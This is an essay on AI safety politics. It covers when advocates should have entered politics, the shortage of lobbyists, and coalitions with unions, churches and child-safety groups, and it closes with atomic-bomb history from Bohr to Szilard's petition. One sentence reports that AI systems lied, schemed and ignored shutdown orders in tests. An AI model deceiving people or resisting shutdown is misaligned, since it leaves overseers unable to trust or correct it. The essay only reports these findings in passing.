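Grace claimed that societies have often held back valuable technologies out of caution or ethical concern. Many people in the industry disagree. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, published an essay called "The future of AI is already written". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects that view and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop.

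Such predictions have failed before. Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 WIRED routinely presented human cloning as the future. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote there that fear of clones was "just another form of racism". Cloning is on Grace's list of technologies that countries have barely pursued, even without an explicit agreement. But cloning is a weak test of economic pressure, because it is hard to see who would have made much money from it.

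Her vaccine example is partly wrong. She wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, the bacterium behind strep throat and rheumatic fever, from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. The trouble began with a study published in 1969, in which researchers gave a partly purified vaccine to 21 healthy siblings of rheumatic fever patients. According to *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape*, two developed rheumatic fever, a third may have, and the study had no control group. In 1979 the FDA prohibited the bacterium and its derivatives in bacterial vaccines. But the FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005) explains that the agency had aimed the rule only at crude mixtures already on the market, and that its advisers had said they were not condemning the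 purified vaccines then under study. Developers took the rule to cover their work as well, and *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines* describes 25 years without a single reported trial.

So officials held back a promising vaccine largely by accident. This supports Grace's view that a fairly small obstacle can stall a valuable technology, and that regulation can slow things down even when it is ignorant. It is also a strong example of the counterproductive rules Karnofsky fears.

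AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examined this question in April 2023, using case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger. Many countries have blocked or discouraged nuclear power, sometimes losing tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year as a result. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Companies that built fewer plants also learned less about building them cheaply.

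But much of the benefit would have been better public health, which no company could have charged for. AI Impacts says this kind of uncertainty about who stood to gain is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they build. Even restraint as strict as that on nuclear power might not be enough for AI, because two power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, while a single powerful AI system might endanger everybody.

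Nuclear power is also poor evidence for starting early, because its opponents won many of their victories after the industry was well established. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the Italian referendum to 1987 and Germany's decision to close its plants to 2011. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is a better example. By Heninger's figures, it could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits and cost about a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Scientists hardly published on it for decades, but after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold. A few respected scientists could apparently hold back a field in which hardly anyone had yet built a career. AI Impacts doubted this would work for AI, which by 2023 already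 had a large body of research and many people who had staked their careers on it.

### Incentives and the shortage of advocates

In a series of essays in spring 2025, Jason Green-Lowe made the most detailed case for moving people into politics. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a group of about ten people who lobbied Congress for AI safety laws.

Green-Lowe began by distinguishing technical problems from political ones. A company that learns of an affordable way to make its AI more reliable will usually adopt it, because its engineers and customers want systems that follow instructions. When the same company decides whether to release a risky model, it stands to keep the profit and prestige, while the rest of the world shares the harm from a disaster. He argued that everyone involved already understands this, so further research into it will not change what companies do. Laws, liability rules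 or compulsory audits might, but somebody has to persuade governments to impose them.

Green-Lowe described a movement's influence as roughly the quality of its ideas (Q) multiplied by the power of its advocacy (P). When P is close to zero, improving Q achieves almost nothing. Legislators don't have time to look for good ideas themselves. Green-Lowe imagined a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six areas of policy, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If technology includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 proposals about AI, each gets one hour a year, with interruptions. His own meetings supported this. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, whose staff were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a legislator's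 local office asked him for material explaining what a data centre was.

Yet by his count, US AI governance had 202.5 full-time equivalents doing research and 55.75 doing advocacy, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. He thought there should be more people in advocacy than in research, because a large field can use dedicated researchers, but a very small one needs everyone doing advocacy.

Green-Lowe made the count in a few hours from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He sorted people mostly by job title and divided managers' time between the two categories. He left out technical researchers, government employees and most professors. He also left out British research groups, although he thought much of their work was relevant to American policy, and including them would have raised the ratio. He did not publish the list because some organisations prefer not to advertise their interest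 in catastrophic risk. He offered to show it to people with specific doubts.

Green-Lowe was not a neutral source, since most of the field's institutional donors had turned his centre down and he expected his staff to lose their jobs. But the imbalance is hard to remove by changing his assumptions. If his own ten colleagues count as advocates, the ratio of researchers to advocates falls to 3.1. If every researcher also spends a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional, it falls to about 2.4. The step from the ratio to his conclusion is weaker, because you can't work out from a count of staff how many advocates a movement needs. For that, he relied on his analogy with builders and his experience of Washington. The figures also describe early 2025, though people were still quoting them in the summer of 2026.

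He also objected to discretion. Some groups worried about catastrophe present themselves in Washington as ordinary national security think tanks. He argued that politicians who believe this have no particular reason to call them in an AI emergency, and politicians who see through it have a reason not to trust them. A community that keeps quiet about its concerns for years will eventually have to explain its silence.

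### Answers to the case for delay

Green-Lowe expected three replies: that nobody knew which policies would help, that the community had not learned how to advocate, and that it had too few senior people.

He argued that some policies are cheap and hard to get badly wrong. His basic proposal was that a company should have to consult somebody else, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before it releases a billion-dollar model. He estimated that his centre's stricter plan would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion, less than 1% of its revenue in 2025. He compared this with the value of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, which is $1 trillion at $1 million per life (0.001 × 1 billion × $1 million).

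The calculation assumes that the law lowers the risk, so it does not address Muehlhauser's worry about policies that backfire. A law that raised the risk by 0.1 percentage points would do a trillion dollars' worth of harm. A better answer to that worry is that it is hard to see how the proposal, a second opinion before release, would make a catastrophe much more likely.

Green-Lowe thought people could learn advocacy only by doing it. Advocates who felt unready could start with a less controversial bill or in a state legislature, but writing more policy papers would not teach them to persuade a senator. He admitted that even skilled campaigners need luck. In the summer of 2001, for example, Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights and President Bush was negotiating a guest-worker programme with Mexico. Both were dropped after the attacks of 11 September.

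Some strategists worry that a failed bill rouses opponents and makes the cause look weak. Green-Lowe replied that the opponents will appear whenever a serious bill does. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had a combined 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and most of them would have had those jobs even if AI safety had never existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who hopes to pass a law without the industry noticing, but it is a reason to hurry only if the opposition is also getting stronger, as Green-Lowe believed it was.

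He thought money could solve most of the problem of hiring senior staff. Experienced lobbyists have mortgages and will not join a group with only six months of funding, so he asked donors to commit for several years. He also wanted to double or triple the budgets of existing advocacy groups, train new managers, and pay recruiters about a fifth of a new employee's salary to find candidates. He was optimistic that new advocates could be useful within months. His own centre took all of 2024 to hire its team of ten, partly because it had so little money.

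### Lead times

The case for starting early rests on how long it takes to pass a law and put it into effect. In May 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that if a federal bill were introduced that day with passionate support from both parties, its rules would take effect around October 2027. Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass the bill. The agency in charge would then need several months to hire staff and several more to write detailed rules, and companies would get a few months to comply. This schedule was optimistic because the bill did not have that support. Green-Lowe thought that if donors funded several large advocacy groups immediately, the groups might need three years to build it, and companies would not start to behave differently until 2030.

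States can move faster. In September 2025, California's governor signed a law on the most advanced AI models. It took effect in January 2026, less than two years after SB 1047 was introduced, but it was much weaker than that bill.

Green-Lowe thought the rules had to be in place well before superintelligence, while AI companies were still small enough for a government to overrule. A legislator who finds it hard to vote against a large employer will find it harder still once the army depends on that employer's software. If so, each year of delay does more harm than the one before. But some of the forecasters he cited expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2028. If they were right, a movement that began building support in 2025 started too late to rely on ordinary legislation.

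People who want an early start also often assume that nobody can buy relationships in a crisis, which is only partly true. Lobbyists sell their contacts, and Green-Lowe himself wanted to hire people who had them. The Senate invited MIRI's chief executive to its forum in 2023, before MIRI had made policy its priority. But being invited to a forum is far from getting a law passed, and a legislator who has to decide quickly will probably turn to someone who has been useful before.

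The other premise is that whoever arrives first frames the issue. AI Impacts notes that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as proof that nuclear power should end. By then, opponents had been fighting nuclear plants for more than 20 years, and had stopped one at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964. Their campaign may well have shaped how people understood the accident, although its influence is hard to separate from that of the accident itself.

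### A law or a movement first

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, makes the most ambitious case for politics. He argued that a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly to Americans as one built in California, so a city or country cannot protect itself with its own ban. It would also help little if a single researcher or company stopped, because others would hire the staff and buy the chips. He wanted a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Governments would enforce it with conventional air strikes as a last resort. He wrote the essay after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and much of it explains why violence by individuals would only discredit the cause.

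Yudkowsky cited the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them, yet the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to slow their spread while hating each other. Yudkowsky also reported a small success with the backers of a proposed American ban on new data centres. When they asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words might have had some effect.

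Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about partial measures. Yudkowsky wrote that if a government shut down 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, only slightly later. Grace had criticised the habit of dismissing regulation as worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. She thought even a year or two of delay could be valuable, because safety research would continue, international relations might improve, and public opinion can change very quickly, as it did in February 2020. If she is right, a modest state law can be worth passing for its own sake, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it matters mainly if it makes a treaty more likely.

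The reply, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, supports its call for electoral politics with examples of popular policies that stalled in Washington. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it was still illegal under federal law when the reply appeared. More Americans have favoured than opposed ending the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but the embargo remains. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, yet the government did not ban chrysotile, a common type, until 2024. According to the reply, Congress cannot be relied on to pass even popular laws unless its members fear losing their seats, so AI safety needs an electoral movement.

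These cases show that public support is not enough, which matters for anyone counting on favourable polls about AI. They are less helpful for judging whether a movement would be enough. The organised campaign to legalise marijuana ran for decades and won in many states, but failed in Congress.

Readers of the reply pointed out that several organisations were already lobbying and that other writers had urged support for particular candidates. They were also sceptical of the reply's proposal that Dustin Moskovitz, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, run for president. One reader preferred a 10% chance of persuading whichever major candidate won to a 1% chance of electing a sympathetic outsider. The author answered that the two plans were compatible, and that politicians would not listen until a campaign had shown them that voters cared.

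### What a campaign in 2016 would have lacked

None of this establishes that AI safety advocates should have taken their case to voters in 2016. The best demonstration they had then was a program that played Go, while a campaigner in 2023 could ask a legislator to open ChatGPT. They also would not have agreed on what to ask for, since Muehlhauser found little consensus among specialists even five years later. Green-Lowe himself accepted that deep uncertainty is a good reason to hold off when a field is very young and still defining its basic concepts. He thought the field had passed that point by 2025, when AI systems had already lied, schemed and ignored shutdown orders in tests. He wished that large-scale lobbying had begun "a few years" before that.

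The objection is weaker against quieter preparation, such as getting to know officials, training advocates and learning how a bill becomes law. Green-Lowe's schedule implies that a movement starting with very little needs about five years to change what companies do. People who wanted rules in force by the release of ChatGPT would have had to start in 2017, when they had an argument but no product to point to.

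It is also hard to know how often early campaigns work. Grace listed technologies that societies had held back, and AI Impacts has collected more, though by October 2023 its researchers had investigated only three. Failed campaigns are much harder to find because most left little behind. In the early 1970s, for example, several prominent ethicists wanted doctors to give up on in vitro fertilisation before any child had been born that way. They spoke out early and openly but lost, and few people now remember them, though most who do are probably glad of the outcome.

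## Expert channels or a broad coalition: the dispute over allies

People who wanted the AI safety community to enter politics early still disagree about which allies it should have sought. Some advocates of AI laws would work only through expert channels. Others think officials will ignore a few hundred specialists unless unions, parents or churches support them.

### The case for staying small

Anton Leicht wrote in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the AI safety community had two political assets, the credibility of its experts and broad but unorganised public support for regulating AI. He thought a popular movement could waste both.

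Leicht's evidence for the value of unorganised support was a vote that summer, when 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had spoken for the opposition, and their colleagues believed that the public anger behind them was spontaneous. Leicht argued that a legislator who hears from 5,000 campaigners cares little about their votes but takes them as a sign of how many other people feel the same way. If donors recruited the campaigners, a practice known as astroturfing, they are a much weaker sign, and officials may start to dismiss genuine complaints as well.

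He expected the public to judge the whole field by its loudest protesters, which would damage the experts' credibility. Research on environmental protest suggests that militant groups can help the moderate ones if people can tell them apart, but in AI safety the same donors often fund both. The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, Transformer reports, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down the AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. Sherman said he regretted the language.

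Leicht also thought a movement would stop focusing on catastrophe. Campaigners hold on to the demands that brought them in, but useful demands on AI keep changing. A movement built in 2023 to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can measure reductions in extinction risk that way, so members of an AI movement would drift towards related causes with clearer victories. He also said that the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union could not transfer its supporters to another issue, but this example is weak because many of them have since gathered behind Nigel Farage again, over immigration.

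He accepted some public involvement, preferably through narrow groups that could credibly speak for their own members, such as artists on copyright or the youth organisation Encode on sexual images of children.

In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht urged advocates to settle the policies that need precision before voters start to care about them. Once voters care, he thought, the fate of an AI law would depend more on prices and the national mood than on its contents. He thought rules for the most advanced models need this precision because a clumsy rule might lead companies to keep their strongest systems for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He answered the objection that this approach is undemocratic by arguing that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first, and that voters can judge the result at the next presidential election.

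All this depends on companies being willing to compromise. Leicht admitted that if they oppose every rule, advocates have good reason to raise the alarm in public. Their record is mixed. Much of the industry fought SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, and some of its leaders then paid for an election fund. But California passed a weaker law a year later, and Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that supports regulation, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy.

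### The case for organised constituencies

Alex McCoy is a progressive organiser who led the left-wing half of Humans First, a campaign group launched in March 2026. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the law. If the AI safety community stays away, he said, "its concerns will be left out". He called Leicht's view an example of the community's "anti-politics".

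McCoy did not think good arguments could ever outweigh the industry's money. He wanted AI safety advocates to ally with groups that could use the power of workers, customers and voters. Those groups would mobilise over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these issues symptoms, and saw the underlying problem as a set of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody.

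There is good evidence that the risk of extinction alone does not move many people to act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition is easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in support.

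McCoy's diagnosis is less convincing. An uncontrollable superintelligent system would be dangerous whoever owned it, and making billionaires accountable would not fix that. Accountability might still help, because accountable executives would find it harder to take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

The two sides now agree on more than they did. Leicht predicted in ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* (August 2026) that members of the next Congress would feel they had to act on AI. McCoy would prepare for that by organising voters, while Leicht would give politicians workable proposals that suit what they already want to say. For example, he thought someone should have worked out what a democratic socialist could sensibly propose about AI and jobs before Senator Bernie Sanders took up the subject.

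### The survey of 17 experts

Advocates of a coalition often cite *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a survey of 17 AI safety experts. In semi-structured interviews about the community's mistakes, nine experts named its reliance on abstract theory and eight named its insularity.

Most of the complaints about insularity had little to do with political allies. Two of the eight people regretted the poor relationship with AI ethics researchers. Others wanted more contact with universities, more respect for the social sciences, or less jargon. The published summary of these answers does not mention unions, churches or conservatives. Under a separate heading, three people said the community had underestimated what it could achieve through the public and through policy. Another three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

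The survey's sample was small and not representative. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* objected that many of the interviewees were close to Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder. If so, it is notable that so many insiders complained of insularity. The survey is evidence that the field's culture was closed, but much weaker evidence that particular outside groups were ready to become allies.

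### Labour unions

The best case that an alliance was missed involves the unions. In 2023 Hollywood's actors and writers went on strike, partly over AI. The actors won control over digital replicas of themselves, and the writers won a rule that studios may not replace them with generative AI. A year later the actors' union endorsed SB 1047, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. So by 2024 at the latest, a union with its own grievance was willing to support a bill about catastrophic risk, though the bill was still vetoed.

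In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered people from across politics in New Orleans to agree on what became the institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, helped to draft it after months of conversations with Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder. She found that her union's rules for AI in schools had much in common with his ideas. She said the two organisations had been on parallel tracks "for quite a while without knowing it", according to the website AI Chief. The institute also has a labour outreach officer, Wes McEnany, who spent more than a decade at a large service workers' union (Future of Life Institute, *Wes McEnany*).

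By then the unions were writing their own demands. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter about AI in the workplace from labour groups and their allies. The Future of Life Institute signed it only after Congress had received it. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human safety driver in every robotaxi. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers AI and labour, told Understanding AI that the head of the largest US union federation would probably have no clear answer on what AI policy should be. He also said that Sanders's talk of extinction had alienated some people on the labour left.

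### Child-safety groups

Encode shows that an early alliance could work. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was in high school, to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Four years later, the group that had started over unfair algorithms co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

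Parents' groups mostly want to keep children away from sexual content and manipulative chatbots. Littlejohn's *Fighting for a Better Future* describes conservatives who had been coordinating through a Signal chat and decided they needed a proper organisation. Their aims included age limits on AI companions. In March 2026 a coalition called the Alliance for a Better Future announced plans to spend at least eight figures that year on protecting children from AI (Mitchell 2026, *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*). Its loyalties are unclear, because Gage lists it after the November elections as an ally of the industry's election fund.

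AI safety groups also had to compete with AI companies for these allies. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that some child-safety groups left a coalition in the spring of 2026 after realising that OpenAI was funding it. Common Sense Media, one of the best-known American organisations in the field, was asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to fund an institute on children and AI. Campaigners who first approached such groups at that point to warn about superintelligence had much less to offer than the companies did.

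### AI ethics researchers

AI ethics is the study of harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. It was an established field by 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In principle, the field was the most natural ally. Adam Gleave, one of the 17 experts, pointed out that both sides want independent audits and tests that a system must pass before release. He compared the two sides to environmentalists who care about birds and those who care about sea levels.

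Relations between AI safety and AI ethics researchers were already bad. Some people in AI safety dismissed present harms as trivial beside extinction. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* had heard that ethics researchers were uncooperative when alignment researchers approached them, but added that "maybe we are just bad at politics". This is hearsay, but the public record also shows hostility. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause cited a paper that Timnit Gebru had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She and her co-authors responded that the letter distracted from what companies were already doing to people. In 2026, AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* described the fear of extinction as a way for executives to shift attention from current harms.

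The two sides disagreed about facts as well as manners. AI safety starts from the belief that AI will become extremely powerful, and many of its critics thought this was marketing. This disagreement would have made a joint movement very difficult. But they could have agreed to campaign for audits without anyone changing their mind, and such an agreement was probably possible for several years before 2023.

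### Conservatives, churches and opponents of data centres

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes an attempt to organise conservatives around AI safety. People had discussed the idea for years, according to Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's programme *War Room*. Allen opposes attempts to transcend human nature through technology, but was never convinced that AI would ruin everyone. He met the leaders of the Center for AI Safety in 2025, and that summer they began planning what became Humans First. The centre incubated the group and lent it money.

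McCoy ran the left half of Humans First, and the right half was run by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In April 2026, about a month after the public launch, Humans First became a conservative organisation with Kremer as chair. McCoy later left the group that was supposed to carry on the left-wing work. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways".

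Leicht's prediction about astroturf came true almost exactly. In June, for example, The Daily Wire attacked Humans First's populist packaging and pointed to organisers with left-wing pasts. Transformer found such criticism mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, but thought it had contributed heavily to the split. The criticism seems to have mattered less elsewhere. At a New Jersey data centre protest co-hosted by Humans First, most demonstrators the reporter met knew little about the group beyond its name.

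Churches took an interest in AI well before ChatGPT. The Southern Baptists' policy arm published principles on AI in 2019, and the Vatican followed with its Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Its first signatories included Microsoft and IBM, so technology companies had also found an ally in the Vatican. Religious conservatives have since worked with AI safety groups. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, supports the principles agreed in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute.

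Opponents of data centres are the one group that AI safety could hardly have recruited much earlier, because most of the projects they oppose are recent. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, that normally drew about three. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, a concern that Understanding AI considers greatly exaggerated. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes these disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. If so, the opponents would be more open to an alliance, although many of them only want the data centre built somewhere else.

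### How delay loses allies

An organisation that has no position on AI may adopt the view of whoever explains the subject first. Once it has its own demands, its leaders have made promises to members and its staff have decided who is to blame, so a latecomer has to ask them to change course. The teachers' union is now among the backers of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC. Gage summarises the belief behind such groups: the problem is who controls AI, rather than the technology itself. Other organisations have also settled on their own priorities. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counted 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found that only one used the word "takeover" and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risks.

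This explanation assumes that the groups would have listened earlier. Sceptics reply that these groups had no grievance about AI before 2022, so there was nobody to ally with. The sceptics are mostly right about the general public, which may not have had a grievance until even later. In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence (2025) still described complaints about AI as fragmented and people as more infatuated with it than afraid.

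Some potential allies were already organised by 2020. In 2017 the Teamsters lobbied successfully to keep heavy trucks out of a House bill on self-driving vehicles. In August 2020 British school leavers marched against the algorithm that had set their exam grades, and the government abandoned it within days. Encode and the churches were also active by then. But none of these groups was worried about machines escaping human control, and an AI safety researcher in 2017 could have offered the Teamsters very little. Early contact would have built familiarity and some trust, but probably would not have led to a joint campaign.

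The more harmful delay came after 2023. By then, unions had concrete demands, politicians were listening, and the AI safety community had decided to enter politics. Yet much of its organised work with labour and conservatives began in 2025 or later. Even Humans in Control, a cross-partisan grassroots group founded by someone from within the community, started only in January 2026.

One commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* defended the movement's earlier isolation, arguing that its first members had so little political talent that they would have failed and perhaps done damage. That may be true, but their lack of talent was also a reason to hire people who had it.

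### What a coalition costs

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and stop it from raising electricity bills. Transformer called safety a "very junior partner" in the alliance behind the bill. The bill did not define "safe" or include a plan for an international treaty. Sanders spoke at length about extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

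A ban on data centres would at least slow AI development in the United States, but many of the allies' other demands would do nothing about catastrophic risk. A government could require safety drivers in robotaxis, payment for actors' digital doubles and age limits on chatbots, which may all be good policies, without affecting the development of superintelligence. Politicians could then tell voters they had dealt with AI. Leicht therefore thinks broad coalitions are better at stopping laws than at writing them. Musicians in Nashville and people afraid of extinction could all oppose the moratorium on state laws, but they had no shared idea of what should come next.

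Allies also bring their own quarrels. Spitfire News criticised a Humans First organiser for praising Blackburn, who had suggested that her online safety bill would protect children from transgender influences. In London, a programmer worried about extinction joined a march that PauseAI had organised with a left-wing group, and left feeling that he had supported a general protest against big technology companies.

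*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that prominent advocates should keep quiet about all politics except what their central aim requires, such as treaties and licensing. It gives the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth and keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances, which would lead people to doubt the warning. This rule would allow a joint campaign for audits, but it would be awkward in a coalition whose members expect help with their own causes in return.

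As a simpler compromise, PauseAI US welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they support its proposed solutions, according to Transformer. This condition keeps the group from trading away its demand for a pause, but it also excludes any union or parents' group that does not want one. PauseAI US's protests have often been very small.

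## Nuclear weapons: private warnings before 1945 and public campaigns after

Wartime secrecy at first limited the physicists who built the atomic bomb to expert channels. Within three months of Hiroshima they had an office in Washington, and unions and women's groups came to support them. They lost nearly every argument they made in private and won several that they made in public. This suggests that speaking out helped, but secrecy also ended with the war and the scientists began asking for different things, so it takes some care to tell which change mattered.

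### Bohr's approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt, 1944

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and learned in England that the Allies were building a bomb. Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023) reproduces a lecture in which Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, described Bohr's proposal. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to collapse after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin while the three countries were still allies and nobody had a bomb. They would offer to share the benefits of atomic energy, and in return every country would be open about anything that might threaten the others.

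Few scientists have had better access to political leaders than Bohr. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's part of the project, supported him, and the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944. Bohr met Churchill that spring and Roosevelt in August.

The meeting with Churchill went very badly, and Bohr could hardly get a word out. His follow-up letter did not make up for it. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he spent several paragraphs on the splendour of the American factories and the harmony between British and American colleagues. He gave only one sentence to a possible competition over the weapon and the problem of controlling it, and he never named the Soviet Union.

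Roosevelt was friendlier, and Bohr left encouraged. But Bohr's suggestion that scientists in different countries could make the first unofficial contacts infuriated Churchill, according to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024). Roosevelt and Churchill met in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, and initialled a note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944). In it they rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb, although Bohr had not proposed this. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

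Even well-informed officials misunderstood Bohr. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, discussed him with Roosevelt later that week. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records Bush's belief that Bohr wanted to reveal the bomb immediately, threaten Germany with it and let Britain and the United States keep the peace together. This was nearly the opposite of Bohr's plan. Roosevelt mostly wanted to know whether his officials trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had heard of a secret project. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would harm relations with Russia, but he did not say so because Churchill's science adviser was in the room.

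Bohr tried again with a memorandum in March 1945. He warned that if the Allies waited until they were far ahead in an arms race, their offer might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. Roosevelt died in April, and Oppenheimer did not know whether the president had read the memorandum.

Bohr could hardly have started much earlier, since he had known about the project for only a few months when he began. A clearer letter, or an ally to brief Churchill beforehand, might have prevented some of the misunderstanding. It is much less likely that Stalin would have accepted the offer. The secrecy that kept Bohr from recruiting allies had not stopped Stalin's spies from reporting on the American and British programme, and von Hippel writes that Stalin started his own in 1943 after receiving their reports. Oppenheimer said that nothing he knew of Stalin's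 behaviour gave "any shred of hope", though he thought an early approach might have reduced Americans' faith in secrecy.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition, 1945

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the German refugee James Franck, signed a dissent.

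In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island". They warned that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the bomb's first appearance, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck and his colleagues also argued that if no agreement was possible and a race was inevitable, the United States should want the race to start as late as possible, and should not reveal the weapon while it had only a few.

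Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide there falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report left out the lives the bomb would probably save. On 16 June Compton, Oppenheimer and two other scientific advisers reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Stimson may never have seen the Franck report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of it, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

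Leo Szilard, another of the seven, had drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, the next secretary of state, who refused to show it to President Truman. Szilard then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), in which he and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked Truman on 17 July not to use atomic bombs unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had rejected them. An earlier draft had opposed using the bombs at all.

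The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces the petition's route. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, insisted on official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Groves kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman read it before the bombing. Officers at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee had stopped people from signing because the text implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, saying that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure.

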